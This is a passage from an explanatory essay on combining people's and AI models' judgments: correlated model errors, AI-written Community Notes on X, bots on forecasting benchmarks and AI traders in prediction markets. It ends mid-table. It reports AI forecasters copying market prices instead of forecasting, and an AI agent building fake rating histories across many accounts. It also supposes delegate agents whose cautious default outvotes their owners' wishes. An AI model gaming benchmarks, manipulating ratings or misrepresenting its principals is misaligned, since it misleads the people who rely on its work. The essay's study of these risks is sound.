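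Giving copies of one model different evidence can also make their errors less alike. Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, had a model listen to recordings of city council meetings and classify each speaker as an official or a member of the public. One run heard examples from other meetings, another heard speakers from the same part of the meeting, and a third heard the people who spoke just before and after. The majority vote of the three runs classified 87.7 percent of the speakers correctly, compared with 86.7 percent for the best single run. With 1,761 speakers, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.097).

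### Mixed groups of people and models

People are a more promising source of varied errors. In *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025), people and 18 LLMs judged how likely news headlines were to be real. Half the headlines were genuine, and half had been altered by swapping the groups they mentioned, such as men and women. Individual people were right 55 percent of the time and individual models 61 percent, but the models' errors were much more alike than people's.

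The researchers then formed groups of eight and combined each group's judgments in two ways. One was a plain average. The other gave each member a different weight for headlines about age, ethnicity and gender, based on how well that member had done on other headlines.

| Group of eight | Plain average | Weights by topic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Models chosen at random | 65.2% | 70.1% |
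| Models with the best general test scores | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and random models | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| People and the best-scoring models | 67.8% | 81.3% |

Adding people to randomly chosen models slightly lowered the plain average. The mixed groups did clearly better only when the organizers picked good models or knew whom to trust on which topic. Weighting participants by topic requires headlines with known answers, which a fact-checking service may have but a committee facing a new question will not. The models date from about 2024, and people could help less if models were much further ahead of them in accuracy.

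Another way to combine human and AI judgments is to ask one person and one AI system separately, and to call in a second person only if they disagree. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) finds this at least as accurate as a majority vote of people, provided the AI system is as accurate as they are. Suppose each person and the AI system are right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The first two agree on the right answer 64 percent of the time and disagree 32 percent of the time, and the second person settles 80 percent of the disagreements correctly. The final answer is right 89.6 percent of the time, the same as for three people voting, but the method takes an average of only 1.32 human decisions per question.

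### AI-written notes on X

On the social network X, volunteers in the Community Notes program write short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Since September 2025, AI agents have also written notes, but human ratings still decide which ones appear.

To join as a rater, a person needs an X account more than six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record. An AI writer must use an account that is not already a contributor, so it proposes notes but does not rate them. These rules do not stop a human rater from asking a chatbot for its opinion.

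A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The algorithm then explains each rating as a sum of four terms, which *Understanding Birdwatch* (after the program's original name) writes as

*r* = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is to people of any viewpoint. The last term is the product of the rater's viewpoint and the note's slant, so it is positive when the two match. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics. X displays a note if *i*ₙ is high enough.

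Suppose 80 out of 100 raters call each of two notes helpful, μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and each has a viewpoint of either −1 or +1. If 80 percent of each camp likes the first note, the best fit is *i*ₙ = 0.3 with no slant. If the 80 people who like the second note all belong to one camp and the 20 who dislike it all belong to the other, slant explains every rating and *i*ₙ is zero. A majority vote would treat the notes alike, but this algorithm scores the first higher.

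The algorithm also pulls *i*ₙ toward zero when there are few ratings. In a simplified version, a note with *n* ratings that average *d* above the expected level gets a score of *dn*/(*n* + λ), where λ sets the strength of the pull. If *d* is 0.4 and λ is 5, the score is 0.2 after five ratings and 0.36 after fifty, so late notes start at a disadvantage.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human notes. But the AI writer could start only after enough users had flagged a post, and its notes received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker counted only the raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18). Raters near the political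 center rated the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a zero-to-one scale. The difference was almost as large among raters on the left, but only about 0.01 among those on the right.

The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and reports a more favorable result. AI agents wrote 7.4 percent of the notes but 13.9 percent of those displayed. Unlike Li and Bakker's comparison, however, this one does not hold the posts fixed, so human writers may have chosen harder or more obscure posts.

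By June 2026 a single AI system, the Community Writer, was producing 52 percent of the notes displayed on X's Community Notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system for X's operator, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). It drafts notes with two versions of the company's Grok model, one of them trained on what raters had found helpful. Other models discard drafts that raters would probably dislike. Once a note is up, the system checks its ratings every minute and may delete it after as few as three ratings.

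Those steps save volunteers' time, and the system's notes used only 22 percent of all ratings. But the steps also select for notes that raters approve of, and those can be false. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97 percent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but it was published in 2024, before AI writers joined. The evaluations of AI notes above measure approval, and a plausible note with a respectable source could win approval from both camps and still be wrong.

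Human raters can reject bad notes, but if Grok tends to overlook a certain kind of falsehood, the program depends on other writers to notice it. For now, people still write notes where AI doesn't, as 30 percent of posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal. Another 42 percent had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues take the 42 percent as a sign that people saw an AI note and were satisfied, but perhaps no human would have written about those posts anyway. The R Street Institute found that the number of human notes stayed fairly stable through March while AI output grew. The news site Indicator, which counted eight bots behind half of the notes, worries that power is passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

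The division between AI writers and human raters is also becoming less strict. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, which X added in February 2026. Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to ratings and suggestions, so contributors now help write the text they rate.

### One operator with many accounts

So far each AI participant has had one vote or one quota. If accounts are easy to get, one operator can open hundreds and have the same model answer through all of them.

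In the earlier electorate of 101 independent people who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 98 percent of the time. If somebody adds 20 accounts that all repeat the answer of one model, which is right 80 percent of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to about 90 percent. With 40 such accounts it falls to about 80 percent, so the people's votes add almost nothing to the model's accuracy. This happens because one judgment is counted many times, even if the operator has no bad intentions and although the model is more accurate than any of the people.

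The Community Notes algorithm makes it harder for one operator to manipulate ratings with many accounts, at least when the goal is to promote a note. If a hundred accounts always rated alike, the algorithm would estimate the same viewpoint for all of them and treat their agreement as support from a single camp. The operator would have to give the accounts separate rating histories, with half rating like one camp and half like the other. That work is tedious for a person, but an AI agent could do it for months.

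Blocking a note takes less work, because hostile ratings from one camp may be enough. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) finds in simulations that bad raters can get past the filter meant to exclude them, and that the algorithm becomes more vulnerable when ordinary raters favor notes from their own side. The simulations reveal a weakness in the design but don't measure how often anyone exploits it. Phone checks and stricter proof that a participant is a person make each extra account harder to get.

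Duplicate accounts give no advantage in some votes. Many blockchain organizations, groups that manage shared money or software through online votes, count digital tokens instead of people. Someone who splits 100 tokens among ten accounts still has 100 votes. However, counting tokens also lets wealthy holders outvote everybody else.

### When there is no right answer

Holders of such tokens often ignore the votes because there are many proposals and each takes time to read. They can pass their voting power to a delegate, such as an AI agent that reads every proposal and votes according to the holder's instructions. Some of these votes concern facts, such as whether code has a flaw that would let a thief empty the treasury. Shared errors do the same harm in these factual votes as on a panel of judges.

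Other votes concern preferences, such as whether to spend the treasury on grants or save it. If 600 holders want grants and their 600 agents all vote for grants, the agents' votes are all correct even though they are highly correlated. A delegate should be judged by whether it votes as its owner would have after reading the proposal.

Agents can have a high average score on that test and still produce the wrong result. Suppose 55 percent of holders want grants, 45 percent want to save, and all hold the same number of tokens. If agents misrepresent 10 percent of the owners on each side, grants still win with about 54 percent. Now suppose the agents represent all the savers correctly but default to caution, and vote to save on behalf of 15 percent of the owners who want grants. They now represent nearly 92 percent of owners correctly, up from 90 percent, but grants get less than 47 percent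 and lose. A shared default is most likely to matter when an owner's instructions are vague, such as "vote sensibly", and leave nearly everything to the model.

Online surveys have a similar problem that is harder to notice. A participant who is paid per questionnaire can have an LLM fill it in, or an operator can enroll many invented participants. If 52 percent of real respondents support a policy and 5 percent of the answers come from a model that always opposes it, measured support drops to 49.4 percent. If the artificial share stays the same, collecting ten times as many answers makes the figure look more precise without correcting the error.

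More accurate models can make surveys worse. If researchers want to learn how many people know the unemployment rate, an agent that looks it up and answers correctly inflates the count.

Public consultations gather both facts and preferences. When a city asks residents about a new bus route, one letter may point out that the timetable misses the last train. That fact is equally useful whether a person or a model spotted it, and whether one letter or a thousand mention it. But when letters support or oppose the route, the city needs to know how many residents hold those views.

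People who take part without AI are not a representative sample either. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that speakers at local meetings are older, whiter and more likely to own their homes than the residents they claim to speak for. In the 1,565 meetings Liu and colleagues analyzed, the public's median share of speaking time was only 10 percent. An AI agent that helps a night-shift worker write to the council could make public comment more representative. But if a thousand workers use the same model, their letters may be so similar that an official mistakes them for one operator's spam and discards a thousand real complaints.

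## Forecasting platforms with many AI forecasters

People and AI agents on a forecasting platform estimate the probabilities of future events. Once the outcome of a question is known, each forecaster and the pooled forecast that the platform publishes can be scored against it.

Metaculus's public figure, the Community Prediction, is a median weighted toward recent forecasts. Under the formula that Metaculus has used, forecasts are ordered from oldest to newest, and the *n*th has a weight proportional to e^√*n*. Among 100 forecasts, the 13 newest outweigh the other 87. This weighting suits people, who often return to a question because something has happened. But an AI agent can rerun its forecast every morning even if nothing has happened, so a few agents that do this could hold most of the weight.

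A minority of bots can move even an unweighted median. Suppose people's forecasts are spread evenly from 40 to 80 percent and every bot says 85. If a quarter of the forecasts come from bots, the median rises from 60 to 67 percent. If two-fifths come from bots, it rises to 73 percent. Once bots make more than half the forecasts, the median is 85 percent regardless of what people forecast.

Metaculus can choose for each question whether to count bots in the forecast it shows publicly. In 2025 it generally counted them only on questions from its bot tournaments, though in September its developers were discussing whether to count them on all open questions.

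### Ten professionals and 274 bots

The tournaments, now called FutureEval, show what such a change might do. Bots answer several hundred questions about the coming months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Metaculus pays ten professional forecasters to answer some of the same questions. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, and the professionals answered 99 of those questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. For yes/no questions, it pooled each team's forecasts with an ordinary median.

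The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. The last column below converts this score into the probability the bots would have assigned to the correct answer on a typical question if the professionals had assigned it 70 percent.

| Tournament | Bot team's score per question | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|
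| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026, top ten bots | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026, top ten bots | −0.26 | 69.8% |
| Summer 2026, all 274 bots | −12.08 | 62.0% |

Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the professionals' lead over the top ten bots in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). This doesn't prove the teams are equal, since the 95 percent confidence interval in spring ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. But a year earlier the professionals had won by 20 points.

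Individual professionals still took the top four places on a combined leaderboard for summer, and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. Bots were doing better in the public Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. In August they held five of the top ten places, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with one of the competing AI companies, but had written a year earlier that language models still couldn't compete with the best people.

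### Why the full team fell behind

The last row of the table matters most for a platform that lets everybody in. A pool of all 274 bots did much worse than a pool of ten. Either the other 264 bots were bad at forecasting, or they all made the same mistakes.

Suppose ten strong bots each have a mean squared error of 0.02, measured against the best forecast anyone could have made from the available evidence. If the errors of any two bots have a correlation of 0.5, the average of the ten forecasts has a mean squared error of 0.011. Now suppose 264 more bots join, and the platform averages all 274 forecasts.

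| The 264 newcomers | Error of the average |
|---|---|
| As strong as the first ten, correlation 0.5 | 0.010 |
| Weak (error 0.06 each), unrelated errors | 0.0002 |
| Weak (error 0.06 each), correlation 0.5 | 0.029 |

Newcomers make the average forecast less accurate only when they are weak and also share errors. Weak newcomers with unrelated errors improve it greatly because their errors cancel, and strong newcomers with shared errors hardly change it. Removing either the weakness or the correlation would therefore probably eliminate most of the 12-point deficit, so the deficit can't be divided into separate parts for each.

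The one exception would be if all the newcomers were copies of a single strong bot. The average would then move toward that bot's own error and end up at 0.019, even though no member was weak. This seems unlikely to explain the summer result. The best bot in spring scored −4.51 on its own, so copies of a bot like that would not lower a team's score to −12.

The spring results are consistent with the bots being weak forecasters that shared errors. Teams of two to ten bots, chosen by their scores on other questions, all scored around −2. Larger teams scored lower, though the decline leveled off at about 50 bots. Metaculus attributes the decline to the weaker bots added as teams grew. But it also ran 62 of the 173 bots itself, to compare language models, and gave them all the same prompt. The best twelve of these all got their news from the same service. The prompt also reminded each bot that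 good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This advice is sensible, but in a season with several abrupt changes, it would lead all 62 bots to give those changes too low a probability.

The strongest bots seem to have differed from one another in more useful ways. The ten professionals in spring averaged about 22.6 points per question on Metaculus's peer score, which compares a forecaster with everyone else. No bot that answered at least 90 of the 99 questions scored above 20.5. As a team, the professionals led the bots by only 1.25 points. The bots must have gained more from pooling than the professionals did, which would be hard to explain if the best bots all made the same errors.

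Metaculus could learn more by recalculating the large team's score twice, once without its own 62 bots and once without 62 equally weak bots from different developers. If removing its own bots improved the score much more, shared errors would be the better explanation.

### How alike the models' forecasts are

Pooling language models' forecasts looked promising early on. In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues combined forecasts from twelve models, weighted equally, and found that the result matched the crowd forecast from a tournament of about 900 people, according to *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026). The 2024 study is now mostly of historical interest, because its models are long out of date and matching an ordinary crowd is no longer the main challenge.

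Spiro measured how strongly forecasting errors correlate across three models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave one probability for 568 Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. They received the question and its background text but no news. The errors, defined as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), had an average correlation of 0.77 between models. Three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones under the effective-number formula.

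That figure probably exaggerates the problem. Both models' errors are measured against the same outcomes, which nobody can predict perfectly, so the errors can be correlated even when the forecasts are not. Suppose two people who know nothing each write down a random number between 40 and 60 percent for a long list of events, half of which happen. Their numbers are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of about 0.99, because both are about 50 percentage points too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. Judging how much diversity the models lack would require the same calculation for people answering the same questions. Spiro compares 0.77 with typical human correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 from an earlier study, which had different questions.

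Some of the shared error was avoidable. The best of the three models had a Brier score of 0.161, compared with 0.084 for the Metaculus community (lower is better), but only the community could follow the news. All three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Subtracting a few points from every forecast might have corrected that.

People who consult AI systems may also start to make the systems' mistakes. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were already open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The study compared the community's forecast at the end of October with the first one after the start of February 2023 to see whether it had moved toward the models' later forecasts. It had (r = 0.20), but the community and the models were both moving toward the truth. When the regression controlled for the true outcome, a 10-point gap between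 the models and the community predicted a shift of only about 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

That negative result is weak, and it can't rule out an influence in 2026. The study had a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and would have needed about 500 questions to have a good chance. It also examined skilled forecasters about two months after ChatGPT appeared, when few people regularly used it.

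Spiro's last comparison suggests that the models may have picked up their errors from people. On technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT, the community's forecasts were too high by 25.0 percentage points and the models' by 24.9. Across five subjects, the biases of the two groups had a correlation of 0.87. The resemblance disappeared in questions that resolved later, but with five subjects and only 60 later questions, that could easily be chance. If models inherit people's biases, adding people to a pool of models will help less than one might expect from combining two groups that reason separately.

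Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the AI forecasting company Mantic, studied which models to use when each question gets five forecasts. They took 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and gave five models research that would have been available at the time. Four were general models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5), and the fifth was an open model that Mantic had trained on past forecasting questions. The researchers scored all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with no more than three from any one.

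The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi. Grok was the hardest model to replace. Removing it and choosing the best combination of the remaining models lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always forecasting 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing the trained model lowered the score by about 0.6 points, and removing either Gemini or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other.

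Grok ranked third in accuracy on its own, but it was hard to replace because its forecasts were nearly as good as those of Gemini and GPT-5 and differed more from them. By the accounting rule for averages, such disagreement lowers a pool's error. The developer of nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in the spring tournament, also includes Grok for this reason.

These gains are small, and the researchers chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, which favors lucky combinations. They give no confidence intervals and treat only the ranking as reliable. The limit of three forecasts per model also excluded teams made up of a single model. Even so, the contrast with Metaculus's 274 bots suggests that five carefully chosen forecasts can include more useful disagreement than dozens that run the same prompt.

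### The parity dispute on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2025). Every two weeks it poses 250 questions generated automatically from data series, such as whether an inflation measure will rise, and 250 from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. It compares the AI forecasters with a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

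*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) reported that superforecasters were ahead of every model in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that it could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions.

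Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected eight days later in *Not So Fast* (2026). It pointed out that the superforecasters had answered the questions once, in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little updating, while AI developers had kept improving their systems for two more years. It also argued that many "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, mainly require looking up statistics. The company had already complained in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) that participants faced many questions under severe time pressure.

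The institute concedes the most serious of these points, which is that no superforecaster has answered the newer questions. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which becomes less reliable over time. The institute says the results suggest parity more than an AI lead, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. The teamwork objection is also fair, but it concerns superforecasters at their best, and the institute had claimed only that AI systems matched the median of a particular group.

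The published scores have also caused some confusion. In April, Good Judgment cited a superforecaster score of 80.3 on market questions, compared with 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. These scores use the Brier Index, which is calculated by subtracting the square root of the (adjusted) Brier score from 1 and multiplying by 100 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, 2026). Always forecasting 50 percent scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) traced the fall to the adjustment, which adds back the average difficulty of all market questions so far. That average had risen because newer questions were harder.

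Good Judgment said that Metaculus's professionals had won all their contests "by a large margin", which was true of the results published by then. In the two newer results, which use new human forecasts on the same questions, the margins are 1.25 and 0.26 points. The case that the best AI forecasters have roughly caught up therefore no longer depends on a human baseline from 2024.

### Copying the price

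In its main tournament, ForecastBench gives participants the market price for each market question as of ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated these prices. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. As a result, it led all other models, including newer ones, on market questions.

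Dominus used the benchmark's public data to check how many entries were more accurate than the market price. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of the 527 would look better by luck.

Dominus says the comparison is with the market price that participants received, but the benchmark's scoring rule uses the price on the day the forecasts were due. This makes the comparison harsher, because the newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 for the older one. A participant who copied the price in the prompt would therefore appear slightly worse than the market, and could be among the 442. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, or about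 three-quarters, scored no better than copying it would have.

Without the correction, two entries, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017), beat even the newer price. Dominus considers it fair to skip the correction for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That reason is good for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's standard from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it ranked so high on the same leaderboard.

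The clearest evidence about the value of the price comes from basic models that ForecastBench runs twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Dominus calculated their median scores on the Brier Index:

| Forecast | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Basic models without the price | 51.5 |
| Basic models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, unchanged | 70.93 |

Without the market price, the models' forecasts were barely more accurate than answering 50 percent every time. Seeing the price improved them greatly, but the models' own reasoning left the forecasts less accurate than the price itself. These models had no access to news, so the result is only weak evidence about systems like Cassi's that search for information.

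The institute's articles confirm how the test works and that GPT-4.5 copied. Dominus calculated the counts of entries and the scores in the table. The institute had also reported that models did better when they received the price, and it keeps a separate leaderboard for models that don't.

A platform can have an excellent record even if most of its participants copy their forecasts from a market. Suppose 95 of 100 participants repeat a market's price of 40 percent, while the other five do some research and say 70. The median is 40. When the market moves to 70 a week later, the 95 follow, so the platform's forecasts are as accurate as the market's. But anyone who could see the market learned nothing from the platform, because the median didn't reflect the five researchers' forecasts, which held the only new information. Research costs money and copying is nearly free, so participants who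 are paid for accuracy alone have little reason to do research.

A better test is whether combining a forecast with the market price is more accurate than the price alone. If the market is 10 points too high and an AI forecaster is 15 points too low, a mixture of 60 percent market and 40 percent AI is exactly right, even though the AI was less accurate than the market. A forecaster that copies the market is also 10 points too high, so no mixture helps. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that, on 1,610 questions from a popular prediction market, its system was slightly less accurate than the price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. The system's forecasts evidently contained information that the traders had missed or underrated.

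To guard against copying, Metaculus had bots in its early tournaments answer before the Community Prediction became visible. Bots can still look up market prices elsewhere.

The Financial Times tested an AI system on American interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system did about as well as the market and cited trackers based on market prices as a main source. Superforecasters were more certain than either the system or the market that rates would fall in September 2025, and they were right. Their advantage on that one decision was tiny, because a forecast of 100 percent instead of 92 improves the Brier score by less than 0.01.

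Copying is much harder to detect when a system doesn't explain its forecasts. On the ForecastBench leaderboard, one anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67 percent of questions. It may have copied the price, but a forecaster can also match the market independently. About half of all market questions have a price within 5 points of 0 or 100 percent, and if the market price implies a 1 percent chance for a candidate, any sensible forecaster will give a similar number. Two good forecasters who read the same news will often agree on harder questions too.

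Human forecasters could also see the market price in 2024. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The forecast would look the same whether that person had spent an hour checking the price or no time at all. Running a system with and without the price would show how much its forecasts depend on the price, but ForecastBench has these paired runs only for its own basic models. Outside developers don't publish what information their systems had.

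## Whether AI traders can combine private information in a market price

A trader can make a market price more accurate by combining it with its own information, which a forecaster that only copies the price cannot do. How well this works depends on what the trader infers from earlier trades. That inference is easiest to follow in a market with an automated counterparty, where a formula turns every trade into a price.

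### How a trade reveals what a trader knows

The usual formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. Traders can buy "yes" shares, which pay $1 if the event happens, or "no" shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. When traders have bought *y* yes shares and *n* no shares in total, let

*C* = *b* ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

A purchase costs the amount by which it raises *C*. The price of a yes share is the rate at which *C* rises with *y*:

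*p* = e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

A no share costs 1 − *p*. The operator chooses *b*, and a given purchase moves the price less when *b* is larger. The operator also subsidizes the market and can lose up to *b* ln 2 if trading opens at 50 cents, or about $69 when *b* is 100. That money goes to traders who moved the price toward the truth.

For the bill that may pass by the end of June, *b* is 100 and the price is 0.50. A trader who puts the chance at 70 percent wants to buy. Moving the price to 0.70 takes 100 × ln(7/3), or about 84.7 shares, and costs 100 × ln(0.5/0.3), or about $51.1. The trader makes $33.6 if the bill passes and loses the $51.1 if it doesn't, so at a 70 percent chance the expected profit is about $8.2. Buying more would lower the expected profit, because each further share costs more than 70 cents and is worth only 70 cents to this trader. A trader who thinks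 only about the current trade therefore stops buying when the price equals its own estimate, and anyone who sees the price stop at 0.70 can infer that estimate.

Suppose traders A, B and C each have a separate clue that the bill will pass. Each kind of clue turns up in 70 percent of cases where a bill passes and 30 percent of cases where it fails. If the bill was equally likely to pass or fail before any clues, one clue makes the odds of passing 7 to 3. The clues are independent given the outcome, so each one multiplies the odds by 7/3, and all three together make them 343 to 27, or about a 93 percent chance.

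Trader A buys until the price is 0.70. Trader B infers A's clue from that price, adds its own and buys until the price is 0.84. Trader C does the same and stops at 0.93. Each buys 84.7 shares, because each multiplies the odds by the same factor and the number of shares depends only on that factor. But A pays $51.1, B pays $65.9 and C pays $75.4, so traders with equally good clues earn less the later they trade.

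The traders can go wrong in two opposite ways:

| Clues | What the traders do | Final price | Price the clues justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate | Infer one another's clues | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Three separate | Ignore earlier trades | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| One, held by all three | Recognize that it is the same | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One, held by all three | Count it three times | 0.93 | 0.70 |

The last row shows a particular danger with copies of one AI model that have all read the same article. If the true chance is 70 percent, a price of 0.93 has an expected Brier score of 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 expected from the opening price of 0.50. In that case, trading made the price less accurate.

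The copies lose money on this mistake. If the true chance is 70 percent, B loses an average of $6.6 on its purchase and C loses $16.1. An outsider who knew that all three had the same clue could correct the error by betting the price back down to 0.70, and would make almost $23 on average. But only a trader who can tell copies from independent buyers will see this opportunity.

### When theory predicts success

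For some contracts, the market price can fail to combine traders' private information even when the traders are perfectly rational. Suppose one trader sees the result of a coin toss, another sees the result of a second toss, and a contract pays $1 if the two coins match. Each trader thinks the chance of a match is 50 percent, whichever result it saw. At a price of $0.50, neither has a reason to trade, even though together they know whether the coins match.

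A contract is separable if traders can't get stuck like this. More exactly, it is non-separable if, for some starting probabilities and some price, two things are true. In every situation that is still possible, each trader's private information leads it to expect exactly that price, but in at least one of those situations the contract's true value is different.

Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, proved that the price of a separable contract approaches the value that the traders' pooled information supports. This holds in every equilibrium, where no trader could do better by changing only its own strategy. Intuitively, if the price settled anywhere else, at least one trader would have information suggesting that the contract was too cheap or too expensive. That trader could profit by trading, which would move the price again. The result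 also covers traders who delay or bluff to earn more later.

Ostrovsky also gave a test for separability that resembles a vote. Roughly, a contract passes if each trader can cast a positive or negative number of votes, based only on its own information, so that the total is positive when the contract pays and negative when it doesn't. A contract that pays if at least two of three facts are true passes, because each trader can cast +1 if its own fact is true and −1 if it is false. No such votes exist for the matching coins.

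The theorem assumes that traders are fully rational, and it is somewhat fragile even then. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed that separable contracts can fail to combine traders' information if some traders have only vague probabilities in mind and dislike that vagueness. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, point out that a small change in what traders know can make a separable contract non-separable, but show that the problem nearly disappears if traders can buy more information cheaply enough. In the coin example, the market is no longer stuck once one trader pays to see the other coin. AI agents could help by making research cheaper.

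Human traders don't reliably match the theory either. Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, ran three series of experiments in which theory predicted that prices would reflect traders' information equally well. Prices reflected it well when there was a separate contract for every possible outcome, or a single contract worth the same to everyone, but very little when traders valued a single contract differently. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, in *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, later failed to replicate Plott and Sunder's success under the original conditions. They succeeded with a modified design, but concluded that one should expect this only in limited circumstances. Galanis cites an analysis of 664 laboratory markets by Page and Siemroth, in which prices reflected almost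 all public information but less than half of what traders knew privately, so AI traders could do better than humans without being perfect.

### Three AI traders with different information

Galanis tested AI agents on four separable contracts, so theory predicted success with all of them. Each contract depended on three facts, such as whether a company's sales in country A had exceeded 1 million. Each fact was equally likely to be true or false. Three agents, A, B and C, traded in that order for three, six or nine turns in total. They used an LMSR with *b* set to 100. The instructions listed how far various purchases would move the price, so the agents didn't have to calculate this.

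At the easy level, the contract paid if at least two of the three facts were true, and all three were. Trader A knew only fact A. Since it was true, the contract would pay unless facts B and C were both false, so Trader A should have moved the price to 0.75. If fact A had been false, the right price would have been 0.25. Trader B could infer from the price that fact A was true and, knowing that fact B was also true, could be certain that the contract would pay.

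At the medium and hard levels, the contract paid only if all three facts were true. All three were true at the hard level, so the price should have gone from 0.25 to 0.50 to 1 as each agent traded on its fact. At the medium level, fact C was false. Trader C knew this and always traded last, so it could set the right price without learning anything from the others. Success at the medium level is therefore poor evidence that agents can interpret trades.

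The very hard level reversed what the agents knew. Each saw the other two facts but not its own, and the contract paid if exactly two facts were true. In reality all three were, so it paid nothing. The solution goes as follows:

- Trader A sees that facts B and C are true. Depending on fact A, the total is two or three, so A sets the price at 0.50. If B and C had both been false, A would have known that the contract couldn't pay and would have set the price at 0. Everyone can now infer that at least one of them is true.
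- Trader B sees that facts A and C are true and leaves the price at 0.50. If fact C had been false, B would have inferred that fact B was true. It would then have known all three facts and moved the price to 0 or 1.
- Trader C can infer from B's inaction that fact C is true. It already knows that the other two are true, so it should push the price to 0.

This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat but their own. The models described the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it separately, but apparently none recognized it in the market.

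In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and two small models that can run on an ordinary computer. In April he ran another 576 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the table, a market is successful if its last price was within 0.1 of the correct price.

| Level | Right price | Trader C's belief from its own information | Median probability on the right outcome, January | Successful markets, January | Successful markets, April |
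|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.75 | almost 1 | 68.5% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 0 | 0 | almost 1 | 69.3% | 100% |
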